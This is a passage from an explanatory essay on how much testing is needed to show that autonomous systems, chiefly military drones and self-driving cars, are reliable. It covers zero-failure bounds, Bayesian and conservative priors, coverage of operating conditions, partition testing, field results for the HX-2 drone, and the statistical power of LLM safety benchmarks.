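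The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, brought the argument to a wide audience in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Testing other claims would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, that they were safe enough.

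Their comparison with existing test fleets is out of date, because companies have since put far more self-driving cars on the road. But much of the later mileage comes from cars already carrying paying passengers, so it doesn't help decide whether to let them do so.

The airliner argument is also out of date in one respect, because faster computers have made it possible to run far longer tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed with this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years. Testers then have to worry about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the results are scored correctly. A million simulated flights won't show that the drone's failure rate is below one in a million if there is a 1% chance that the simulator draws fog wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which other writers had credited to them, that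 testing can never demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed limit, such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

Most military requirements are far less strict than these. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because their owners accept more complicated technology in exchange for protection from the enemy. A reconnaissance drone that misses one tank in fifty may be well worth having. But the argument fully applies to rare and terrible failures, such as an armed drone attacking its own side. Showing that this happens in fewer than one engagement in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without such a failure, which is more than any military will run on a range.

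### The power of AI safety tests

AI companies can run trials much more easily than armies can, since a trial of a chatbot takes a few seconds, but their tests are often too small as well. Kaur examined eight sets of prompts that researchers use to test the safety of language models. Kaur assumed that an older model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a newer one to 0.5%, and calculated how often each test would detect the improvement. The table shows four of the eight tests. Its last column gives the chance that a model that answers one prompt in a thousand harmfully would give no harmful answers in the whole test.

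| Test | Prompts | Power to detect the improvement | Chance of a clean run at a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12% |

None of the eight reached 80% power, which would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. If a company halved its model's rate of harmful answers, the test would usually fail to detect the reduction.

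Kaur still sees value in the tests. Putting a limit on one model's failure rate is easier than comparing two models, and a clean run on AdvBench shows that a model's harm rate on such prompts is below about 0.6%. That is useful for common kinds of harm. For harms that would be disastrous at a rate of one in 100,000, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

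The percentages depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed, and the tests measure different things. XSTest, for instance, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. So the table is a poor guide to which test is best, but it shows that a few hundred trials can reveal little about an event that happens once in a hundred trials.

### What prior knowledge adds

So far the drone's 30 flights have been the only evidence considered. A Bayesian assessor would also use what its makers learned before it flew, from testing the camera, running the software in simulation and perhaps building a similar drone. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If the prior already favours low failure rates, the assessor needs fewer trials to reach the same confidence.

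The results should change the assessor's mind more when they are much more likely under one failure rate than another. A drone that fails 10% of the time is only about a fifth as likely to make 30 clean flights as one that fails 5% of the time. But a drone that fails 1% of the time is 86% as likely to do so as one that fails 0.5% of the time. The 30 flights therefore help the assessor tell bad drones from mediocre ones, but they are almost no help in telling good drones from very good ones, so the assessor has to rely on the prior for that.

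The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under this prior, the probability of n successes in a row is 1/(n + 1). After n successes, the probability that the next m trials will all succeed is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the drone, this gives a 97% chance that the next flight will succeed (31/32), but only a 24% chance that the next 100 flights will all succeed (31/131), so a unit that flies the drone daily should expect a failure within a few months.

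The uniform prior is too pessimistic for most real systems. Before the first flight, it assigns a 50% probability to the drone failing more than half the time, and no sensible company would submit such a drone for testing. But a stronger prior can have the same effect as adding clean flights that never took place. An assessor whose prior is equivalent to 270 clean flights needs only about 30 real ones to support the 1% claim, and therefore has to justify the prior.

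Littlewood and Strigini went through the usual explanations in 1993 and found something missing from each:

- **Similar products.** The makers' earlier drones worked well. But there may be few of them, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.
- **A good development process.** If a company has used its method on ten products and all ten met their targets, the same arithmetic as above gives a 92% chance (11/12) that the next one will. That is encouraging, but it leaves a one-in-twelve chance of a product that misses its target.
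- **Backup systems.** Two separately written programs might catch each other's mistakes. In experiments they did improve reliability, but by much less than they would have if they had failed independently, because hard inputs tend to defeat both.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that several of these together justify more confidence than any one of them, but thought the gain would be modest. But they were writing about systems required to have one-in-a-billion failure rates. A prior that is far too weak for an airliner might be adequate for a drone that has to succeed 95% of the time.

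Some parts of a system also deserve a much stronger prior than others. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that prior confidence in a self-driving car could rest partly on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods. A weapon could have a similar device to keep it inside its assigned area. Verifying that device would justify confidence that the weapon will stay in the area, but not that it will recognise what it finds there.

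### Conservative Bayesian methods

Even an assessor with good evidence can rarely justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Choosing a convenient prior distribution adds unchecked assumptions, which can determine the answer when there are few or no failures. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a method to avoid this problem, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%". Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

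Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a drone fails on at most 0.1% of its missions, and wants to show that it fails on less than 1%. If the drone has no failures in testing, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%, where an unacceptable drone is hardest to tell from a good one. Under the formula that Zhao and colleagues derived, the drone then needs 83 missions without a failure to reach 95% confidence, compared with 299 without any prior. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 569.

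After the 30 flights the drone has made, the first assessor's guaranteed confidence is about 92%, up from 90% before the first flight. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, so a commander who is told 92% should ask what evidence supports the 90%.

Zhao and colleagues did the same calculation for the RAND problem. An assessor who was 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. No amount of driving without a death would support a claim that the cars were more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor's prior gave no reason to believe it.

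A single failure can eliminate the reduction in testing that prior confidence allows. For a stricter claim, with one recorded death, the conservative method required 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while an ordinary calculation with a uniform prior required 1.15 billion. The higher requirement makes sense because an assessor who expected almost no failures and then saw one has good reason to doubt the original expectation.

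Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts whether trials were independent, a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with a few. A long run without failures might mean that the system is reliable, or only that each success was close to a repeat of the one before. A few isolated failures, each followed by a recovery, are evidence against the second explanation. They also found that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, a long enough run of good results will reduce it further, which makes testing futile. In their analysis, assuming independence was sometimes safe and sometimes far too optimistic.

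The method's reliability depends on the quality of the trial records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by stepping in when it shouldn't or by staying silent when it should act. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor who assumes the worst about the missing detail can still be dangerously overconfident. The drone can fail in the same two ways, by reporting a tractor as a tank or by missing a tank. Recording the type of failure adds a few seconds to each trial, but recovering that information later could mean flying the trials again.

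## Coverage of operating conditions

The drone's 30 flights without a failure put an upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate only if they were a random sample of the missions it will fly. Suppose the testers never flew in fog, but one mission in ten will be foggy. The test flights then put a bound on the failure rate for the other missions but give no information about the failure rate in fog.

*Coverage* is the share of the mission mix that falls in conditions the trials represent. Call this share c, and suppose the drone fails on at most a proportion u of the missions in those conditions. They add at most c × u to the overall failure rate. On the remaining missions, a share of 1 − c, the drone might fail every time. The overall failure rate is therefore at most

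c·u + (1 − c)

After 100 flights without a failure, u falls to about 3%. With coverage of 90%, the bound on the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1, or 12.7%. More flights in the same conditions reduce only the first term, so even unlimited flights without a failure would leave the bound at 10%.

| Coverage | 100 clean flights | 1,000 clean flights | Unlimited clean flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
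| 90% | 12.7% | 10.3% | 10% |
| 70% | 32.1% | 30.2% | 30% |

A few flights in the missing conditions would lower the upper bound on the failure rate far more than the same number in conditions already tested. Thirty flights in fog without a failure, added to the first 100, would cut the bound from 12.7% to about 4.4%, even after allowing for the chance that either group of flights was lucky.

The formula assumes that the drone fails on every foggy mission, which few drones would do. A commander who had good reason to think it fails on at most 30% of them could use that figure instead and get an overall bound of 5.7%. The clear-air flights can't support that figure, so the evidence would have to come from another source, such as a simulation or a similar drone's record. The coverage figure is also an estimate. If a fifth of the missions are foggy instead of a tenth, the worst-case bound rises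 to 22.4%.

### How quickly the conditions multiply

Testers can easily add a familiar condition such as fog to a test plan, but covering the combinations of conditions is harder. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors that testers of autonomous systems may need to consider: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, light, wind, currents, the angle of the sun and visibility. If each factor has four levels, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 100 trials a day, testers would need about 29 years to try each combination once, and a single trial would give them little evidence of how often the system fails under that combination.

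The list also includes terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly units. The department thinks the number of combinations could easily reach billions or trillions. Fifteen factors with four levels each produce just over a billion combinations, and twenty produce just over a trillion.

Many of these combinations, such as snow at 40°C, will never occur, and others are very rare. Testers who have tried one combination in a thousand may therefore have covered most of the mission mix or almost none of it, so the fraction of combinations tried is a poor substitute for c.

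### Choosing which combinations to fly

In *design of experiments*, testers change several factors together, in a pattern that lets them separate the effects afterwards. If they instead started from a standard short-range flight in clear weather and changed one factor at a time, they would never learn what fog does at long range. With two levels each for weather, range and surroundings, there are eight possible flights, and a simple design uses four of them.

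| Flight | Weather | Range | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Near | Open field |
| 2 | Clear | Far | Trees |
| 3 | Fog | Near | Trees |
| 4 | Fog | Far | Open field |

Suppose the testers measure how long the drone takes to recognise a tank. They compare the average of the two fog flights with the average of the two clear ones. In each pair, one flight is near and the other far, and one is in the open and the other among trees, so the separate effects of range and surroundings cancel out.

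The effects of trees and distance don't cancel if the two interact. Suppose the drone normally takes 10 seconds, fog adds 20, and trees and distance add 20 together but nothing separately. Flight 1 then takes 10 seconds and the other three take 30. The fog flights average 30 seconds and the clear flights 20, so the testers conclude that fog adds 10 seconds, half the true figure. They would have found the mistake by flying all eight combinations. Testers who use the shorter design save flights, but they have to assume that interactions are small.

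*Combinatorial testing* uses similar plans to look for faults. Its designers assume that one condition, or a few together, trigger most failures, so they include every small group of conditions somewhere in the test. The three factors above give 12 pairs of conditions, such as "fog, trees" or "clear, far". Each flight contains three pairs, and the four flights together contain all 12, which is called pairwise coverage. A drone that always fails in fog at long range would fail flight 4. But no flight combines fog, long range and trees, so the test would miss a fault that needs all three.

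The reduction in flights grows with the number of factors. Ten factors at four levels each have 720 pairs of conditions. A few dozen flights can cover every pair, while testing every full combination would take more than a million. Covering every group of three conditions takes at least 64 flights.

The two methods also make different assumptions. In a designed experiment, analysts often fit a line or curve to the results and use it to predict performance at levels they did not test. This works if performance changes smoothly; a radar's range, for example, might fall steadily as rain gets heavier. Combinatorial testers instead assume that one tested value represents its whole level and that a fault appears whenever its conditions occur. The second assumption fails if, for example, the drone misses only half the tanks in fog at long range, because testers who fly it once in those conditions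 have an even chance of seeing no fault.

Neither plan on its own gives the failure rate to expect in service, because the test flights are not a random sample of the missions the system will fly. Half the flights in the table are in fog, no matter how rare fog will be on real missions.

NIST, the US standards agency, offers a tool that measures which combinations of conditions a set of tests contains. Software testers usually measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but a neural network runs much the same code on every image, so that measure shows little about how well it has been tested. NIST concludes that measuring coverage of the inputs "may be the only way to evaluate test adequacy for autonomous systems". According to a presentation at a workshop of the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, testers must also consider sequences of inputs. A drone that tracks vehicles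 over time may behave differently when it flies from fog into sunlight than when it has been in sunlight all along.

### The dispute over autonomous systems

The Pentagon's operational testers have been confident that these methods work. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) promoted them in a 2013 plan. It said that they give "defensible rationales for test adequacy" and complained that the department did not use them consistently. *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation*, a 2016 DOT&E briefing, claims that design of experiments "ensures adequate coverage of the operational envelope" and that a calculation of statistical power determines how much testing is enough.

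The briefing's examples include the F-35 fighter, which has seven kinds of mission, from close air support for ground troops to attacks on air defences. Planners used designed experiments to spread the test flights across the conditions of each mission, and to compare the F-35 with the older A-10 at close air support. The briefing also describes a Navy simulation of ships defending themselves against cruise missiles. Analysts use it to study threats that they can't reproduce on a test range, but they had only four live tests to check it against.

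Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses reached a much less hopeful conclusion about autonomous systems. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, consider the system's *state space*, which includes the contents of its memory, the mission and its possible courses of action as well as the conditions around it. They argue that:

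- the space is too large for testers ever to try even a representative sample of it;
- the system's responses are too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee coverage;
- nobody is likely to know the distributions from which to draw a random sample, "even in the absence of an adversary".

The first argument is weaker than it seems, because the accuracy of a random sample barely depends on the size of the space it is drawn from. A poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. Similarly, 299 trials drawn at random from the mission mix, all without a failure, show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, whether the mix contains a thousand combinations of conditions or a trillion.

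A learned system's performance can drop abruptly, as it did when Fei and colleagues made modest changes to a robot's camera angle. A smooth curve through a few test results would probably miss such a drop, which is a good argument against predicting performance between tested points.

The third argument is the most serious because it also rules out random sampling, which requires knowing how often each condition occurs. Climate records give a fair idea of how often a region has fog, but nobody records how often a tank stands beside a combine harvester in low sun. The mix of conditions also depends on the drone's own behaviour, since its camera captures different images when it flies lower.

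The dispute is partly about wording, since DOT&E promised "adequate" coverage and Sparrow and colleagues deny that anyone can "guarantee" it. The two sides are also discussing different machines. The F-35 has a pilot who can deal with a combination of conditions that the planners left out. Sparrow and colleagues accept ordinary testing for simple automatic functions such as an anti-lock brake, which compares one easily understood sensor reading with a threshold and so has a state space with few dimensions. Designed experiments are still a sensible way to choose the conditions for an autonomous drone's test flights, but they are a poor basis for claims about combinations it hasn't flown in.

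Sparrow and colleagues prefer to search the state space for failures. They also want instruments inside the system, so that testers can tell whether a failure began in its perception, reasoning or choice of action. Testers would combine all the evidence in an *assurance case*, a written argument that links it to a stated claim about the system. Militaries already rely on such arguments for explosives, which they field after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. No affordable series of trials could show that the chance is so low.

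### The Pentagon's current advice

In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense still recommends design of experiments, as part of a set of statistical methods that its regulations require. But it tells testers to use these methods in repeated rounds, choosing each round of tests based on the results of the last, and says that no single method can produce enough evidence.

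The process starts with large batches of cheap tests on one component, such as the camera and the software that detects targets. Testers can try a very large number of scenarios in simulations that run faster than real time. They use the results to find where the system begins to fail, then run their expensive live trials near that point, because they learn little from a trial whose outcome is almost certain. If the live results differ from the simulation, they look for the flaw in the simulation, correct it and run the batch again. They then add components until they are testing the whole system in realistic conditions. The guidebook also recommends adversarial tests, in which testers look for weaknesses, and its companion guidebook on AI recommends supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs.

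This is a better use of 30 flights than flying all of them in clear air, where success is easy, but like debug testing, it does not directly estimate the failure rate.

Coverage also depends on the simulator, which can only produce conditions that somebody has put into it. If nobody modelled low sun on wet camouflage netting, the simulated tests will not include it, however many scenarios are run. The department's guidebook warns that simulated worlds may leave out real complexities and that testers may rely on them too much. Its claim elsewhere that simulation offers a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases" is therefore too strong.

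### Two systems outside their tested conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that an experimental target-recognition program had lost accuracy when conditions changed, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the military news site Defense One. The program first worked with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to about 25%, although its confidence estimate was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

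The case is evidence that good results in one set of conditions can be a very poor guide to results in another, but it doesn't show which change caused the worse results, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. These are three factors with two levels each, so a plan like the four flights above could have begun to separate their effects. The article also doesn't report the number of trials, and the program is now several generations old.

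The HX-2, a small attack drone from the German company Helsing, is a more recent case. Its software finds a target, a human operator confirms it, and the drone then completes the attack by itself. Helsing says the drone hit its targets close to 100% of the time in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. At the front in Ukraine, it hit five of 14 targets, according to a Ukrainian document described second-hand in Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. In a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, it hit 15 of 17, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.

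Fourteen attempts give only a rough estimate of the hit rate at the front, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 65%. But bad luck is a poor explanation for the difference from the trials. If the drone's true hit rate were 90% and the attempts were independent, it would score five or fewer hits in about one of every 800,000 series of 14. Something about the front, the particular drones or the scoring must have differed from the trials.

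Reports disagree about what went wrong. The German newspaper Die Welt attributed most of the misses to problems with the drone itself, including unstable video, limited ability to lock on to targets and awkward touch controls, rather than to Russian air defences. Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* recounts that Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed jamming and said some of the drones lacked features Helsing had described as standard. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), Helsing rejects several of Bloomberg's conclusions, including a high failure rate at take-off, and calls the hit rate of the first flights "encouraging".

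Reporters from the German broadcaster DW later joined a crew near Pokrovsk for *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The soldiers chose a day when the wind, rain and cloud conditions were suitable, but the drone's motor failed to start at the first attempt. The sky then clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew abandoned the mission. On a later flight, in better weather, they hit a truck. Helsing told DW that the drone had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment of its wartime performance.

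Unlike the Air Force program, the HX-2 had many reported problems that were unrelated to recognising targets. Motors and radio links, like neural networks, need testing across operating conditions. Soldiers who fly only in good weather will get a better hit rate, but only because they are flying easier missions, and they may not always be able to wait for such weather.

### Opponents who choose the conditions

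An enemy that learns where a drone performs badly can make those conditions more common by using more camouflage nets, for example, whereas fog doesn't become more common because a drone performs badly in it. Suppose a drone misses 1% of uncovered tanks and 50% of tanks under nets, and 5% of tanks have nets. Its failure rate is about 3.5%, and testers could measure this accurately with enough random trials. If the enemy then learns about the weakness and covers every tank, the failure rate rises to 50%. The testers made no statistical mistake, but their estimate no longer applies because the enemy has changed the mix of missions they sampled from.

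Enemies would always choose the condition in which the drone does worst if they could, but they have to discover the weakness, nets take time to put up, and a tank that has to stay under a net can't do much fighting. The failure rate in war will therefore usually lie between the rate in the tested mix and the rate in the worst condition that the enemy can realistically create.

Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds partly autonomous drones, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. But he considers it effective in massive offensives, where targets are in the open. A success rate averaged across both settings would be too high for the front and too low for massive offensives.

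Air defence is a larger example, though the figures should be treated with caution. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russian ballistic missiles in August 2025 but only 6% in September. Russia had altered its missiles to follow a normal path, then dive steeply or manoeuvre to evade Patriot interceptors.

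The change of flight path probably explains only part of the fall. Deliveries of interceptors from the United States had also slowed. OSW, a Polish research centre, notes that the percentages include systems other than Patriot. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, warns that a few unusual attacks largely determine the monthly figures. RUSI's *Iskander* cites a longer record: between September 2022 and late October 2025, Ukraine intercepted 227 of 939 such missiles, or 24%. Defenders had stopped all or most of the missiles in only 18 of 345 attacks. On that evidence, August was an unusually good month, and some decline was likely even if Russia had changed nothing.

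An opponent's changes can also reduce coverage after testing ends. If the drone's trials covered 90% of its missions at the time, and new jammers and decoys later reduce that to 50%, the bound rises from 12.7% to 51.5% even if the drone has not failed once. Helsing told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to changing jamming.

Testers can ask an opposing force to look for conditions in which a drone performs poorly, so that engineers have specific weaknesses to fix before an enemy finds them. If the opposing force finds none, the commander knows only that one team, with a few weeks and the equipment available, failed to fool the drone. An enemy may have years to try and a captured drone to practise on.

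## Coarse grids of test conditions

Testers who have flown the drone in fog at long range may tick a box marked "fog, long range". The same box includes foggy, long-range missions over dense woodland, so these count as represented in a coverage figure even though the testers never flew them. Whether that is justified depends on how the testers divided the conditions into boxes.

A *partition* divides the operating space into *cells* that do not overlap and together fill it. A *refinement* of a partition splits some of its cells into smaller ones. A cell is *homogeneous* if the system succeeds everywhere in it or fails everywhere in it. One trial is enough for a homogeneous cell, because any other trial there would have the same result. In a mixed cell, the result depends on where in the cell the testers run the trial. A partition with mixed cells is too *coarse* to separate success from failure.

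Engineers often assume that a system will perform the same way throughout each cell of a test grid. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of a car's brakes. The testers divide speeds into four bands and assume that, within the band from 30 to 80 km/h, a test at 35 km/h will have the same result as one at 72. This assumption saves a lot of driving, and it is reasonable when engineers understand the physics of the brakes. But if the brakes failed only between 60 and 65 km/h, a test at 35 would miss the fault.

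### Bounds on where the drone is competent

Suppose an earlier version of the drone was less capable but perfectly predictable, so that in any given condition it either always succeeded or always failed. Its testers distinguish four kinds of weather, five ranges and five levels of clutter, which makes 100 conditions. They can't test all of them, so they group the conditions by weather and range into 20 cells, each containing all five levels of clutter. The table shows how many of the five levels the drone can handle in each cell, which is what the testers are trying to find out.

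| | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | 4 km | 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Rain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Snow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fog | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The drone succeeds in 83 of the 100 conditions. It fails at every level of clutter in two cells, fog at four and five kilometres, and at only the highest level in seven others.

In *Rough sets* (1982), the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced a way to describe a set when the available categories are too broad to pick out its members. The method replaces a vague concept with two precise ones (Pawlak 1997). The *lower approximation* contains everything that surely belongs to the concept, and the *upper approximation* contains everything that possibly belongs. The difference between them is the *boundary region*.

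The concept here is "conditions where the drone is competent". The lower approximation contains the 11 cells, or 55 conditions, where the drone always succeeds. The upper approximation contains the 18 cells, or 90 conditions, where it succeeds at least sometimes. The boundary region is the seven mixed cells. A tester who knows only whether the drone succeeds always, sometimes or never in each cell can conclude only that it is competent in between 55 and 90 conditions.

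This gap is not sampling error. With enough random flights, the testers could learn that the drone succeeds 80% of the time in each mixed cell and work out the total of 83, but they still couldn't tell which 83. A commander who wants to find tanks in a dense wood, in rain, five kilometres away would be told that the drone succeeds 80% of the time in rain at that range, even though it is certain to fail on this mission.

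Testers with a small budget may fly one trial in each cell, at a random level of clutter. Each mixed cell then has an 80% chance of passing, and all seven pass with probability 0.8^7, or 21%. When that happens, the testers see two failures in 20 flights, both in thick fog at long range, and reasonably conclude that the drone works everywhere else. They believe it works in 90 conditions, seven more than it does. If they always fly at medium clutter to keep the comparison fair, all seven mixed cells pass every time.

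Repeating the flights is an inefficient way to find the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in every mixed cell, the testers would need 23 random flights in each of the 20 cells, or 460 in total. They could have flown all 100 conditions once with less than a quarter as many flights.

### Where to draw the lines

When testers refine a partition, the lower approximation grows or stays the same, and the upper one shrinks or stays the same. How much the gap between them narrows depends on which dividing lines the testers add. The next table compares five ways of dividing the same 100 conditions.

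| Partition | Cells | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Weather and range | 20 | 55 | 90 |
| The same, with clutter levels 1–2 separate from 3–5 | 40 | 69 | 90 |
| The same, with clutter levels 1–4 separate from 5 | 40 | 83 | 83 |
| Every condition separate | 100 | 83 | 83 |

Testers learn nothing from grouping conditions by weather alone, because each kind of weather includes both successes and failures. The two partitions with 40 cells each take 40 flights to test, but one leaves a gap of 21 conditions, while the other leaves none and would show exactly which conditions the drone can handle. Testers would double their work without learning anything more if they split the cells by something that makes no difference to the drone, such as the day of the week.

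Finding the better line requires some idea of what makes the drone fail. An engineer who knows that the drone's software was trained mostly on pictures of open ground would suspect clutter, and would test each cell at its lowest and highest levels of clutter. If more clutter never helps the drone, those two flights per cell are enough to identify both approximations. But this method relies on an assumption about the drone, and such assumptions can be very wrong, as they were for the networks that learned to rely on the ground around a vehicle.

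Real systems are also less predictable than this drone. A vision model may recognise a tank on one pass and miss it on the next in what looks like the same condition, so hardly any cell is perfectly homogeneous. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore relax the definition for machine learning, requiring only that the *probability* of failure be the same throughout a cell. They would keep refining the grid until testers expect this to be true.

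That is a sensible goal, but it is hard to check whether a grid meets it. Wiesbrock and Großmann ask whether testers of a pedestrian detector should divide people's heights into four bands or into five, six or ten. Testers could decide by comparing failure rates in different parts of a band, but this takes many trials. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that confirming a developer's claim of a 5% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes at least 9,326 tests in a single cell, even if the testers accept a one-in-five risk of error. That many tests may be possible with stored photographs, but not when each test requires flying a drone in rain at four kilometres.

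### The cost of smaller cells

Refining the grid also spreads the same trials over more cells. The table shows the bound that the zero-failure formula gives for each cell if testers divide 100 flights without a failure equally among the cells. The last column uses a stricter calculation, which gives a 95% chance that all the cells' bounds are correct.

| Cells | Flights in each | Upper bound for one cell | Upper bound if all must hold together |
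|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 26% | 41% |
| 20 | 5 | 45% | 70% |
| 100 | 1 | 95% | over 99% |

To bring the upper bound on the failure rate back to 3% in each of 100 cells, the testers would need 10,000 clean flights. A report that lists one success in each of 100 conditions looks far more thorough than one that records "100 flights, no failures", but it gives almost no assurance about any particular condition unless there is separate reason to think that the cells are homogeneous or that the drone behaves similarly in neighbouring ones.

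The same flights may still support a strong claim about the drone's missions as a whole. Suppose each of the ten cells in the table accounts for a tenth of the missions, and the testers chose their flights at random within each cell. The failure rate in any one cell could be as high as 26%. But it is almost impossible for all ten rates to be that high, because the drone would then have had only a one-in-twenty chance of completing each cell's flights without a failure, and it did so in all ten. The 3% bound on the overall failure rate still holds.

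This works because the testers allotted their flights in proportion to the mission mix. Suppose half of all missions fall in one of the ten cells, but that cell gets only ten of the 100 flights. The drone could fail on 26% of the missions in that cell and on none elsewhere, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 13% instead of 3%.

A wrong allocation of tests also distorts the measured success rate. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a network that classifies pictures of pedestrians, which its developer reported to be about 95.5% accurate. When they chose pictures evenly across all combinations of features, including rare ones, they got a significantly different figure. Choosing each feature as often as it really occurs brought the result much closer to 95.5%, and accounting for correlations between features, such as age and height, brought it closer still. They drew their pictures from the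 network's own training set, so the experiment shows only that their method can reproduce the developer's figure, not that the network would be as accurate on a street.

With a fixed number of trials, the best partition is often between the coarsest and the finest. Suppose the testers of the earlier drone have only 20 flights and want to predict its result in all 100 conditions. If they treat the whole operating space as one cell, they will see mostly successes, predict success everywhere, and be wrong about 17 conditions. If they fly once in each of the 20 cells and extend each result to its whole cell, they will be wrong about 11 on average. If they treat every condition as its own cell, they will know 20 results and have to guess the other 80. If they guess success for all 80, they will be wrong about 14.

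*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reaches a similar result for learning systems, which also have to decide how many kinds of situation to distinguish. In its model, distinguishing more situations does not always reduce the expected error, and the best division, given enough time to learn, makes every situation equally likely. Testers might copy this by splitting common conditions finely and leaving rare ones broad. They could then give each cell the same number of flights and still match the mission mix, but they could easily miss a serious failure in a broad cell of rare conditions.

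### Whether partitions beat random testing

Software engineers have disagreed about partitions since at least the 1970s. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the argument to a 1978 book that recommended random testing for a program's final tests and a 1979 book that called it "probably the poorest" way to choose test cases. Choosing tests at random does seem wasteful, because it ignores everything engineers know about the program.

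*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) begins with the ideal case, in which test inputs are divided into homogeneous groups, meaning that the inputs in each group either all pass or all fail. For a program that reads the lengths of a triangle's three sides and prints the triangle's type, grouping all possible inputs by both the correct answer and the program's actual answer produces such groups. Hamlet and Taylor proved that a test using one input from each group then succeeds if and only if the program is correct.

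The theorem is true but of no practical help. In a correct program, a group such as "should print isosceles, does print equilateral" is empty. A tester who fails to find an input in that group can't tell whether it is empty or its inputs are just hard to find. To be sure, the tester would have to prove that it is empty, which means proving the program correct without testing it. Hamlet and Taylor call this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". The earlier drone has a perfect partition too, with 83 conditions in one cell and 17 in the other, but anyone who could draw it would already know how the drone performs in every condition and wouldn't need test flights.

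After a failure, one can always say that a finer partition would have caught it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to the cartoonist Walt Kelly's joke that archers should "shoot first and paint the target where the arrow falls".

Hamlet and Taylor then simulated partitions that were good but imperfect. Each simulated program had 25 cells, and each cell had a 2% chance of being bad. At least 98% of the inputs in a bad cell caused a failure, compared with fewer than 4.9% in any other cell. The cells also differed in how often a random input would fall in them. Partition testers tried one input from each cell, random testers tried 25 inputs from anywhere, and Hamlet and Taylor compared how often each group found at least one failure. They took this set-up from a 1984 study by Duran and Ntafos and then varied it.

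| Version of the simulation | Partition testing | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 68% | 58% |
| Less homogeneous cells (failure rates above 80% or below 20%) | 96% | 95% |
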